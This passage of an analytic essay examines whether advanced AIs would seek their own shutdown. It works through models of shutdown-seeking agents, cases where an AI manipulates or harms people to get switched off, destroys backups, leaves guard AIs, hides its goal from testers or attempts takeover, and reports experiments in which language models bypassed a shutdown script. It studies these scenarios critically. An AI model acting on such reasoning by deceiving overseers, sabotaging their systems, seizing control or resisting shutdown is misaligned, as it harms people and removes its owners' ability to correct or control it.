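
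The theorem only partly supports the self-termination hypothesis. It confirms that an agent can be as intelligent as the mathematics allows and still seek its own death, so intelligence doesn't guarantee a wish to survive. It also covers a case that Krakovna and Kramar's counting argument left out, a machine for which every moment of running is unpleasant. But the theorem assumes negative rewards and doesn't explain why a very intelligent machine would have them. A programmer can change a reward of 0.3 to −0.7 by editing one line of code, and we have no reason to think that this edit would make a contented machine miserable. If a machine could feel, its good and bad experiences would presumably differ in some real way, which the sign of its reward might not reflect.

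The theorem also requires every reward to be negative. If most ways of running were bad but a few were good, a more intelligent agent would be better at finding the good ones, so its intelligence could keep it running.

### What the model leaves out

Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect all agents to behave like theirs. AIXI can't be computed, and the agents that people do build may behave differently in ways the analysis misses. An agent whose probabilities always added up to one would have no built-in value for death, so its designers would have to choose that value.

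Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. When a program stops producing output, that could mean that the agent's world ends, or only that this particular theory of the world makes no further predictions. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and think treating it as ignorance is just as natural. An agent that did so might prepare for the worst possible continuation. If its rewards were negative, it would then see the missing 10% as a threat rather than an escape.

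An agent that has to learn about its environment has a further problem, because it can never observe its own death. Each time it survives, it gains evidence that its world is safe, and it never gets evidence that it isn't. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that its off switch is equally likely to be completely broken or to work on half of all presses. If it presses the switch five times and is still running, it should put the chance that the switch isn't broken at 1 in 33, or about 3%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course of action it follows shrinks towards zero, however dangerous that course is. It can still believe that other actions would kill it, such as jumping off a cliff it has always avoided.

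An agent that wanted to be off could therefore conclude from a run of bad luck that an ordinary switch would never work, and look for a more drastic way to shut down.

### An AI with only one goal

If negative rewards make an agent try to destroy itself, designers could use them deliberately. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that such an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, rather than improve itself into a superintelligence. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

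Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop the idea into a proposal to build AIs whose only final goal is being shut down. Such an AI would be useless if it could reach its off switch, so the designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them in return for work. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it once the AI had completed enough tasks. The AI would work for people as long as it couldn't crack the code. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off.

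One advantage they claim is that shutdown is much easier to define than something like human flourishing. An AI could count as shut down when its use of computing power fell below some threshold. Developers could train it in environments with a shutdown button and give it a large reward each time it pressed the button.

An AI that wants to be shut down also can't keep working toward its goal after reaching it. An AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. After making a million, it might be 99.999% confident, but it could still raise that figure slightly by making more or counting them again, and it might go on using up resources until it was competing with people for them. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. An AI that wants to be shut down could also hardly believe wrongly that it had succeeded,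 because it would have to believe that it had ceased to exist.

Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest advantage of giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down may be that the goal works as a tripwire. Developers can't easily monitor everything a powerful AI learns to do after its release. If they arranged things so that any dangerous ability would let the AI reach its off switch, the AI would reveal the ability by shutting itself down. One objection is that this gives the AI a strong reason to develop dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such abilities are useful for most goals, so other AIs would have about as much reason to develop them and wouldn't use them to switch themselves off.

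The proposal to build an AI that wants shutdown is useful for testing the self-termination hypothesis, although such an AI would not be evidence for it. An AI that came to prefer shutdown through reflection, boredom or misery would have a similar reason to do whatever the purpose-built AI would do to get itself switched off.

### Near misses

Training an AI to want shutdown could easily produce an AI that wants something slightly different. Goldstein and Robinson point out that if developers reward it for pressing a shutdown button, it might come to care about pressing the button and not about being off. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the shutdown mechanism so it could keep pressing it. It might also learn to want as many shutdowns as possible, and would then need someone to keep restarting it.

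*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a related mistake. If people want an AI to shut down, they will tend to approve of steps that bring it closer to shutting down, and the AI may learn to value those steps for their own sake. It could then keep itself running to go on taking them. The paper reports a similar real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To complete the level, the player has to climb a ladder and get a key. Agents trained with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because that reward also favoured being close to getting the key.

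All of these AIs would look like shutdown-seekers for much of their training, but they would want to stay on or be restarted. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal more deeply into the system by making its rewards negative, as in Martin and colleagues' model. That would avoid any special attachment to the button, but it would depend heavily on a zero point that the designers might get wrong.

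### Getting people to press the button

An AI that can't reach its shutdown button may be able to get someone else to press it. Thornley's theorem implies that, under his conditions, an agent that prefers being off will try to get the button pressed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines what this could involve for an AI that has ordinary goals while it is running but also values shutting down once someone presses its button.

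Suppose the AI's ordinary work is worth 10 to it if nobody presses the shutdown button, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will. The AI could also spend some effort frightening its programmers, which would reduce the value of its work to 8 but raise the chance of a press to 90%. If shutting down after a press is worth 20, working normally is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, while frightening the programmers is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.8, so the AI will frighten them. Soares and colleagues prove that for any manipulative action of this kind, there is some value of shutdown above which the AI prefers manipulation. In this example, that value is 10.25.

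Their own suggestion is to make the AI shutdown-indifferent by making being off exactly as valuable to it as the best it could do by running. If shutdown and normal work are each worth 10 and frightening people is worth 9.8, the AI gets on with its work. Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers would find it much harder to train such a precise balance than a simple wish to be off. But an AI with only that wish would value the work it neglects by manipulating people only as a way of getting switched off.

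People install an off switch so that they can stop an AI that is doing something terrible. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI that knows this and wants to be off, but can't press the switch itself, might do something terrible to manipulate people into pressing it. For instance, an AI that ran a city's water supply might poison the water because it expected people to switch it off within the hour.

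An AI that prefers to be off might only need to convince people that it is dangerous, perhaps by confessing to an escape plan it doesn't have. This would take little effort and hurt nobody, so deliberate harm wouldn't necessarily be its best option. But if owners discovered that their AIs made false confessions to get out of working, they would start to ignore such confessions, and the AI would need to do something more convincing.

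Goldstein and Robinson see this as a problem of designing the AI's surroundings well, not a decisive objection. They imagine an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones to get itself turned off. Its developers would turn it off, learn from what happened and build the next version so that misbehaviour was less rewarding than doing the job. One way would be a "slow shutdown", in which the developers respond to misbehaviour by cutting the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can't manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown, then leave it in that state for a while. They say that anyone making the objection would have to show that nobody could design suitable surroundings, though they admit that this might be true for a superintelligence.

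This is a fairly good answer for the AI that makes animal pictures. Its developers can learn by trial and error because each error produces only a few nasty images. The answer is much less reassuring for the AI that runs the water supply, because trial and error works only if the first failure is small.

A slow shutdown would also deter only an AI that cared how soon it was switched off. Suppose that doing its job would get the AI switched off in a month and misbehaving would get it switched off in a year. An AI that wanted to be off sooner would do its job, but one that cared only about being off eventually would have no preference between the two. If that second AI thought its owners might break their promise to switch it off after a month, it would misbehave.

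Owners could also let the AI shut down whenever it threatened them. Goldstein and Robinson say in a note that people would always have this option if they saw an AI trying to disempower humanity first. This is probably the right response to a single AI, but as a general policy it would teach AIs that threats work, and owners would lose a product they had paid for each time a threat succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson accept that there may be a cost of this kind, which they call a safety tax. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs mainly to test the development process, then giving the released AIs some other goal. They acknowledge that the released AIs would have no tripwire.

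### Staying off

In Ambler's story, when the AI switches itself off, the engineers restore it and it has to begin again. Martin and colleagues' model defines death as never receiving another percept. An AI restarted with its memory intact does receive another percept, so under this definition its shutdown was only a pause. An agent that sought death in this sense would therefore look for an action that its owners couldn't reverse.

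An AI that prefers to be off could have a good reason to run for longer. Suppose each day of running is worth −1 to it and each day off is worth 0. If it shuts down today, there is a 90% chance that its owners will restore it and keep it running for 1,000 days, so shutting down today is worth −900. If it first spends 30 days destroying its backups, it can reduce that chance to 10%. That plan is worth −30 − 100 = −130, which is better than −900, so the AI stays on for a month to sabotage its owners' ability to restore it.

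If the AI could also spend 200 days taking control of every computer that might run it, and this would cut the chance of restoration to 0.1%, that option would be worth −200 − 1 = −201. The AI would still choose to destroy the backups. But if it expected a restored version to run for 10,000 days, destroying the backups would be worth −1,030 and taking control −210, so it would take control. The AI would therefore have more reason to act against its owners the more they wanted to keep it running.

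Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI tempted to disempower humanity before shutting down, in case it gets only one attempt. They reply that this might fail and might lead people to block the shutdown, so the AI would do better just to make a reasonable attempt at switching off. This is convincing if the AI expects people to leave it off. In the example, suppose its owners convince it that there is only a 1% chance they will ever restore it. Shutting down today is then worth −10, and even a month of sabotage would be worse. But a company that had spent billions on its AI would find it hard to make such a promise, and even harder to convince the AI that it would keep it.

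They also expect an AI that wanted permanent shutdown to be less inclined to entrench itself than one that wanted a temporary shutdown. An AI that planned to wake up again, perhaps to pursue some secondary goal, might set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. That seems right but incomplete, because an AI that never wanted to wake up would worry instead that somebody might revive it. It couldn't prevent that once it was off, so it would have to take all its precautions beforehand.

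How many precautions an AI would need to take to stay off depends on what it counts as itself. A restart wouldn't matter to an AI that cared only about the present run of its software, but one that identified with its weights would have to track down every copy. For a model that anyone can download, that could mean thousands of computers in dozens of countries. Even for a private model, a developer's promise to preserve the weights would be an obstacle. Goldstein and Robinson mention a particularly dangerous possibility that a reviewer suggested. An AI might regard itself as identical to all its copies and all similar versions, and try to destroy the world to make sure that all of them were permanently off.

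These problems would be less serious for an AI that cared about things besides being off. An AI that wanted to be off but also cared about people might accept a high risk of being restored to avoid hurting anyone. It could also ask its owners to delete it, and if they agreed, they could do so more thoroughly than it could. The conflict arises when an AI strongly prefers to stay off but its owners are determined to restore it.

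### Leaving guards behind

An AI that is off can't make sure it stays off, but it could leave something else running to do that. Conitzer notes that an AI that wanted to be off might first release several other powerful AIs into the world to make sure it had succeeded.

Such a guard would probably be more dangerous than the AI it kept switched off. Its job would be to stop people from ever restoring that AI, so it would have the same reason to resist shutdown as the coffee robot, except that the reason would be permanent. It would also have a reason to monitor anyone who might rebuild the original. The first AI would have switched itself off, as the self-termination hypothesis predicts, but people would still face an AI that resisted their control.

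Goldstein and Robinson discuss a milder version of this problem. If developers promise to shut an AI down once it has made enough paperclips, it might create other AIs to help with parts of the work, and those helpers might not want to be shut down. They think this is less worrying than it sounds. An AI that builds another AI faces the same difficulties as human developers, since the new AI might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in a harmful way. It would therefore want a safe design for its helpers, and making them want to be shut down is a safe design that suits any task.

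An AI that wants to be switched off would plausibly be careful when building helpers, because a paperclip helper that went wrong could spoil its chance of being switched off. This reason applies much less to guards. A guard couldn't share the AI's wish to be shut down, because it would then abandon its post at the first opportunity. A guard would also start work just as the AI was shut down, so even if it harmed people while preventing the AI's restoration, the AI would have got what it wanted. An AI whose only goal is to be off doesn't care what happens to the world afterward, so it would have no reason to make the guard safe.

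An AI might not need guards if it could destroy the knowledge required to rebuild it, or if nobody wanted it back. To use guards, it would also have to build one it could trust, which might be harder than wiping a few backups. So we should expect an AI to leave guards behind only if it was very capable and would almost certainly be restored otherwise.

### The versions that developers keep

If developers retrain the AIs that switch themselves off, almost all the remaining models will soon be ones that stay on. Suppose that half of a company's early models switch themselves off, and that each round of testing and retraining removes 90% of those models while keeping all the others. The share that switch themselves off would fall to about 9% after one round, 1% after two, and 0.1% after three. The self-termination hypothesis could therefore be true of the models that developers first create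 but almost completely false of the ones they release. If we never saw a released AI end itself, we would learn rather little about what a model that hadn't gone through this selection would do.

Selection might not make the models content, either. In the ten-step example, the developers could stop the agent from choosing death in two ways. They could add 1 to each reward, so that running scores 3 again. Or they could leave running at −7 and punish the agent for shutting down, so that death scores −10. Either way, the agent stays on and passes the test. If a machine's rewards did correspond to how it felt, the second method would produce a machine that suffered at every step and kept going only because the developers had made stopping worse.

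The test would also pass any model that had the goal of shutting down but hadn't worked out how. Such a model might run for years and then stop suddenly when it learned enough. More worryingly, the test would pass a model that knew how to shut down but waited because it expected its developers to restore it and train the goal away. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They also say that their proposal doesn't really help with an AI that behaves well during testing in order to get released.

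Together, these two admissions describe an AI that wants to end itself permanently and hides this from its developers. It does good work, never touches its off switch, and waits until it can erase every copy of itself or prevent anyone from using one. Its developers could not tell it apart from an AI that was happy to help, or from one that was waiting for a chance to take over. They would end up selecting it over more impulsive models, which would shut themselves down as soon as they could and be retrained. It would also have to become very good at evading human control before it could end itself permanently.

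## Whether condemning the world leads to self-termination or to intervention

A machine that secretly wants to be off has decided that ending itself is the best response to whatever it objects to. The fourth of the self-termination hypothesis's five premises is that a machine would probably decide this. But a machine that judges something to be bad, and is disposed to act on that judgement, could also try to change it. Its choice depends largely on what it judges to be bad.

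Suppose that one machine finds its own existence miserable and another finds the human world full of misery. Shutting down would end the first machine's misery. But unless the second machine was causing some of the world's misery, shutting down would leave that misery unchanged and remove an agent that might reduce it.

The miserable machine acts on self-regarding value, which an agent places on its own experience or reward and which ends when the agent does. The other machine acts on world-regarding value, which an agent places on the state of the world and which outlasts the agent. Ambler's three reasons for a machine to end itself (boredom, limits and servitude) are all self-regarding. The idea that a machine would find the human world not worth continuing with is world-regarding, and it doesn't support the conclusion that the machine would end itself.

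A machine distressed by what it knows about the world might only want relief from its distress, or it might care about the suffering itself, and these motives are easy to confuse. We could tell them apart by offering to make the machine believe, falsely, that all suffering had ended. It would accept if it only wanted relief, but it would refuse if it cared about the suffering, because the suffering would continue and the machine would no longer try to prevent it. A machine that cared would have the same reason not to shut itself down.

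### A machine that objects to its own existence

Suppose a hypothetical machine cares only about its own experience. It expects to run for ten more periods, each worth −1, so continuing is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. It could also try to seize control from its owners. If it succeeds, it can arrange its existence to suit itself, which is worth +10 in total. If it fails, its owners will keep it running under much harsher conditions, which is worth −20.

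If its chance of success is p, trying to seize control is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is greater than zero only when p is more than two thirds. With a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth −5, so the machine shuts itself down. With a 90% chance, an attempt is worth +7, so it tries to take over. The machine is equally miserable in both cases and differs only in capability. According to the self-termination hypothesis, highly intelligent machines will end themselves, but in this example the weaker machine does so while the stronger one tries to take control from its owners.

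A weak machine that expected to become stronger might not shut down either. Suppose its chance of success is 50% now but will be 90% after three periods, and the values of success and failure don't change. The three periods of waiting have a value of −3 and the attempt that follows has a value of 7, for a total of 4. The machine would therefore put up with three bad periods, during which it would seem to its owners to be working normally.

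The machine is more dangerous if it can't shut down. It must then choose between trying to intervene and carrying on, which is worth −10, and trying is better if the chance of success is above one third. The risk that its owners will restore it after a shutdown has a similar effect, and could already lead it to sabotage its backups. If there is a 90% chance that it will be restored for ten more periods, shutting down is worth −9, and trying to intervene is better if the chance of success is above about 37%.

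Other changes to the example would reverse the result. If the AI's owners would only delete it after a failed attempt, failure would be worth 0, and even a tiny chance of success would make an attempt better than shutting down. If failure were worth −200, the AI would need a chance of success above 95% to justify an attempt. If its misery came from its own design and controlling people couldn't relieve it, success would be worth nothing, and shutting down would always be at least as good as an attempt. And if the AI could alter itself so that each period was worth +1, it could get the same +10 without fighting anyone or shutting itself down.

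### A machine that objects to the world

Suppose a machine cares only about the state of the world, which it scores at −100 whether or not the machine is running. It estimates that intervening has a 60% chance of raising the score to +50 and a 40% chance of lowering it to −120. The expected score from intervening is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 120 = −18. This is much better than −100, so the machine intervenes despite the 40% risk of making the world worse.

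This machine would gain nothing by shutting down. Even if it could not intervene, the world would score −100 whether it was on or off, so the machine would be indifferent to shutting down.

Several changes would stop the AI from intervening, but none would give it a reason to shut down. It would leave the world alone if its chance of success were below about 12%, or if a failed intervention would lower the score below −325. It would also do so if it thought the world only slightly bad, with a score of −10, and the possible results of intervening stayed the same.

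The machine would have a reason to shut down rather than intervene if the world were bad because of the machine itself. Suppose its owners are using it to run a brutal police state, and the world would score −10 without it. Shutting down, at −10, is then better than intervening, at −18. Thorstad's superintelligence, which removes itself for the sake of the people it would otherwise disempower, is in a similar position. But shutting down is better only if nobody can replace the machine. If its owners have another one ready, the score stays at −100 after it shuts down, and intervening is better.

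A machine could also object both to the world and to its own existence. Suppose that intervening requires it to run for ten more periods at −1 each. It then values intervention at −28 and shutting down at −100. Its misery over those ten periods would have to total more than 82 before it preferred to shut down and leave the world as it was. A less miserable machine would intervene first and might end itself afterwards, when it had nothing left to do.

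### Metzinger's benevolent machine

Metzinger's scenario, Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism, describes a superintelligence that condemns life on Earth out of compassion. Anti-natalism is the view that bringing new sentient beings into existence is wrong or bad. The machine reaches this view in seven steps:

1. It is benevolent. It respects people's interests and the values they gave it, and people recognise it as an authority on ethics.
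2. It knows more about how creatures feel than they do themselves, and it finds that almost none of them achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
3. It finds that suffering isn't simply the reverse of happiness. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, and most people think it is more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier.
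4. It infers that people's own values give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness.
5. It knows that "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence".
6. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
7. It knows that existence bias prevents people from accepting this, and it decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. He admits that step 2 might be false, and suggests that we might make it false for ourselves through meditation, new drugs or changes to our brains. In a variant he calls Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps us do this, so that our lives become worth living. He adds that wild animals would still suffer.

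The machine doesn't need to discover any moral truths. Metzinger thinks there are no moral facts, and his machine only tries to make people's existing values consistent. So the scenario could happen even if the orthogonality thesis is true and Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" fails, but it requires developers to build a machine that cares about us.

Step 2 is harder to establish than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* describes evidence that people misjudge their lives because they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and get used to bad circumstances. A superintelligence could correct for errors like these. But to weigh the good in a life against the bad, it would also need to know how many pleasant hours make up for an hour of toothache, and it is unclear how any amount of data could settle that. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher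 David DeGrazia's reply that people's gladness to be alive may itself be evidence that their lives are going well.

Step 4 is also doubtful, because enough happiness could outweigh suffering even if suffering is more urgent. If each unit of suffering counts three times as much as a unit of happiness, a life with 40 units of happiness and 10 of suffering still has a balance of +10. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would give absolute or only relative priority to avoiding suffering. Its conclusion depends on step 2 if the priority is relative, but step 2 hardly matters if the priority is absolute, because the machine would then condemn any life that contained some suffering, however happy it was otherwise.

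None of the seven steps gives the machine a reason to end itself. Its objection is to the lives of biological creatures, and it might not suffer at all. If it shut down after step 6, the future beings it was worried about would exist anyway. A benevolent machine that accepted the argument would therefore have a reason to keep running as long as it might be able to prevent those lives.

Metzinger doesn't say exactly what the machine would do after step 7. He imagines it gently explaining its findings and trying to persuade us that it is time to bring biological life to a peaceful end. He also predicts that people would immediately declare war on it, and probably on the machine in Scenario 2 as well. A machine that had planned only to talk would then have to defend itself or let people destroy it, and neither would be self-termination. If it believed that its work would prevent billions of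 miserable future lives, it would have a strong reason to defend itself.

The machine's respect for people's interests in step 1 is in some tension with any plan to override them. Most people want to go on living and to decide for themselves whether to have children. A machine could ignore these wishes only by treating them as errors produced by existence bias, but even an irrational wish can matter. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), compares an irrational fear of death to an irrational fear of heights, which is still relevant to whether someone should take the cable car up Table Mountain. A machine that took this view could consider our attachment to life a mistake and still respect it.

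### Smart's world-exploder

Metzinger's machine aims for a peaceful end to humanity, but a machine with similar values might not wait for people to agree. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) describes a human version of this problem. The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it.

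Smart thinks we would rightly call this wicked, and that negative utilitarianism is unconvincing because it implies it. He makes the same point about ordinary murder, which the theory would also support, since most people's future toothaches and illnesses outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing. His example doesn't need Metzinger's claim that most lives are bad on balance, because under the theory the ruler would have the same duty even if everyone were very happy apart from an occasional headache.

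An appalling conclusion gives us good reason to reject a moral theory. But if orthogonality holds, it would not stop a machine from using the weapon if the machine's only final goal was to minimise suffering.

Knutsson (2017) replies that Smart's objection applies equally to traditional utilitarianism, which counts both happiness and suffering. That theory implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace us with other beings if this produced a greater total of well-being, even if the world were already a paradise and the replacements were only slightly happier. So a machine that followed this theory could be a threat to the world without condemning it.

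Knutsson also gives practical reasons why killing everyone might not reduce suffering. If humans died out, there would be room for more wild animals, and nobody would be left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again. An AI that caused human extinction might also expand into space and create far more sentient beings than it had killed. On the other hand, human extinction would prevent people from spreading suffering to other planets, and Knutsson doesn't claim to have settled which considerations are stronger.

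These uncertainties could change the result of the world-regarding example. If a failed intervention might spread suffering through space, its score could be −1,000 instead of −120. The expected score would then be 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −370, and the machine would do better to leave the world alone. But it would still have no reason to shut down. If it thought people might one day learn to reduce the suffering of wild animals, it would have a reason to keep running and help them. Several of these practical obstacles would disappear for a machine powerful enough to end all sentient life and prevent it from evolving again.

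Knutsson mentions a more unusual reason for restraint, which depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. If a machine decides to destroy a world it dislikes, its decision is some evidence that similar minds elsewhere will act in ways it would dislike. If the universe is large enough and contains enough of these minds, what they do could matter more to the machine than what happens on Earth.

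### Preventing lives and ending them

Most anti-natalists would reject Smart's weapon. They think we shouldn't create new people, not that we should kill existing people. A machine that couldn't accept the first claim without the second would go from Metzinger's conclusion to mass killing.

Benatar, the best-known contemporary anti-natalist, argues that pleasure and pain are asymmetrical. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good, and the absence of their pleasure isn't bad, since nobody is deprived. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, no matter how pleasant the life is.

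It doesn't follow that anyone would be better off dead. Benatar distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. People who don't exist have no interest in coming into existence, but people who exist usually have a strong interest in staying alive, which moderate suffering doesn't outweigh. He thinks, for example, that being born without a limb makes a life not worth starting, but not worth ending either. He would like humanity to die out because people stop having children, not because anybody kills them.

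Some philosophers doubt this distinction holds. Christopher Belshaw argues that if some future suffering is a reason not to start a life, it is also a reason to end the life while that suffering is still to come. Benatar replies that this ignores the interest that living people have in continuing to exist. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) describes the question as unresolved and examines two of Benatar's reasons for thinking death is bad: it deprives people of good things, and it annihilates them.

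Epicurus and his followers denied that death harms the person who dies. Benatar accepts that anti-natalism might support ending lives if combined with this view, but notes that very few people hold it. Metzinger's step 5, that nobody can suffer from not existing, comes close to it, and a machine might conclude from this step that a painless death harms nobody. But suffering isn't the only kind of harm. Someone who dies painlessly at 30 doesn't suffer from being dead but may lose 50 good years. A machine that recognised such losses as harms could accept step 5 and still object to killing.

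Benatar's distinction between lives worth starting and lives worth continuing might give a machine a reason to end itself while sparing us. If a life is worth continuing because the being living it has an interest in going on, a machine with no existence bias might have no such interest. It could then think that people's lives were worth continuing and that its own was not. This is a more promising route from anti-natalism to self-termination than a general condemnation of the world. However, the reason is self-regarding, because it depends on the machine's own life containing some suffering. The machine could instead remove that suffering by altering itself or by seizing control and improving its circumstances.

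An AI that applied anti-natalism to machines would object to the creation of new conscious AIs. Metzinger has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, partly because software can be copied and each copy might experience its existence as painful or humiliating. If every new instance of a conscious AI is a new being, a company might create thousands of them in an hour. The AI would prevent almost none of this by shutting down one instance. It would do better to persuade the company to stop, and if that failed, it would have a reason to sabotage the company's computers.

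### If the machine may not impose on others

An AI could condemn the world and still accept a constraint against imposing on others, meaning a rule that it won't force, harm or deceive people even to bring about something it thinks is better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many anti-natalists, for example, recognise strong reasons not to force their policies on people. It also describes Benatar's argument that people shouldn't have children because humans cause so much harm, including the slaughter of more than 63 billion sheep, pigs, chickens and other such animals for food each year. Even here, Benatar asks people only to refrain from having children themselves, not to kill anyone or stop others from having children.

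The constraint against imposing on people has to be very strong to change what the machine does. In the world-regarding example, intervening scores 82 points higher than doing nothing. The machine will still intervene if it subtracts 50 points for imposing on people, but not if it subtracts 100. If we multiply all the scores for the world by ten, intervening becomes 820 points better, and a 100-point penalty is no longer enough to prevent it. A machine that weighs imposing on people against other considerations will do it whenever it thinks enough is at stake.

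The constraint also can't depend on the goal it is meant to restrain. Popper combined his principle about suffering with two others, which Smart summarises as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". Smart replies that we oppose even benevolent tyranny mainly because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run after the end of the world. Knutsson makes a similar point about utilitarians who say that a good person would develop a firm disposition not to kill. If the disposition is justified only because it usually leads to good results, a utilitarian might be expected to set it aside and calculate, especially when the stakes are enormous. Similarly, a machine that refrained from force only because force usually backfires would no longer be safe once it found a case where force would work.

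The outcome also depends on whether the machine is trying to avoid imposing on people itself or to minimise imposition overall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that having a child imposes harm on someone who hasn't consented to it. In one illustration, a millionaire drops gold cubes on a crowded island to make people rich, and breaks a woman's arm. She gains a million dollars, but he had no right to take that risk with her. If creating a person is such an imposition, a machine that wanted to minimise imposition might forcibly sterilise everyone. That would impose on about eight billion people once, but might prevent a hundred billion births. A machine whose only rule was not to impose on anyone itself would leave people alone.

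The same debate includes a case where harming someone without their consent seems right. A man is trapped in a car that is about to explode, and the only way to get him out will break his arm. There is no time to ask him, but he would surely agree. A machine that thought people needed rescuing from life might similarly conclude that we would agree if we saw things clearly. But the machine has time to ask us, and most of us would refuse. The constraint would therefore have to give people's actual refusal more weight than the machine's opinion of what they would want if they were more rational.

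If the constraint holds, the machine can still try to persuade people, withdraw from them or end itself. Persuasion is usually the best choice for a machine that cares about the world. Even a 5% chance of persuading people to make changes that would raise the score from −100 to +50 would give an expected score of −92.5, which is better than shutting down. The machine would probably get further by arguing for better pain relief or less cruelty to animals than by arguing for extinction. But a superintelligence might be able to persuade people of almost anything by saying whatever would work on each listener, which would be close to deception. A scrupulous machine might therefore limit itself to publishing its evidence and answering questions.

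If nobody listened, the machine could withdraw by refusing to help with anything it objected to. It could keep running only as long as the owners of its computers allowed. If they told it to work or be switched off, and it refused to work, the constraint would require it to accept being switched off.

It might also shut itself down first, if it cared about its own part in what was happening as well as the result. A government official who can't stop a cruel policy may resign rather than carry it out, even if someone else will take over. Similarly, a machine might believe that its work was supporting something terrible, be unwilling to use force, and have owners who wouldn't let it refuse. It would then have a good reason to end itself, even if it wasn't bored or miserable. Condemning the world could plausibly lead to self-termination in this way, but only if the machine objected to taking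 part and had a firm rule against imposing on people. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't give it either.

The same rule would make it hard for the machine to stay off. Erasing its stored weights would destroy what its owners regard as their property, and hiding its plans would deceive them. If a hospital depended on the machine, a sudden shutdown could harm people, so the machine would have to give notice and help arrange a replacement. If its owners refused to delete it, it could only switch itself off again each time they restored it.

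## How present AI systems behave when shutdown is at stake

A machine with a firm rule against imposing on people would let its owners switch it off, even during an important task. Researchers have tested whether today's language models allow this, and the results vary widely between experiments. Small changes in wording account for much of the difference.

### The shutdown script

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned it that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

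The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, it resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that the instruction should take priority over any other.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude from this that future AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake. The evidence came from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that survived an instruction to comply came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. Later work removed the effect by making the instructions clearer. The point about Grok 4 is fair, but it understates the initial result, in which models from two companies bypassed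 a shutdown script without being told to. Thorstad finds that unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt it.

In the later work, *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind built a similar environment but used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. Without any instruction about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In most of the others it did things like submitting its answers early, saving its results or reading the script. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs. When they added that this mattered more than any other instruction, and that it should therefore keep running the command, it complied in all 1,000. Telling it to keep running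 the command helped because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown.

They then tried to provoke a survival instinct by telling Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It still complied every time. The clearer instructions also stopped o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from resisting in 500 runs each. In a further test, the shutdown notice came after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time, even without the clearer instructions. This is good evidence that the models had resisted in order to finish the maths, because a model that valued running for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist afterwards.

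Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Schlatter's team had tried clarifying its own instructions, but these worked less well, both in the team's own tests and in DeepMind's version of the environment.

Another possible explanation for Gemini's behaviour is that it took the shutdown message to be part of the challenge. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures that followed an advance instruction to allow shutdown. In the online discussion of the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.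 If Gemini was reasoning like this, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat it took to be real.

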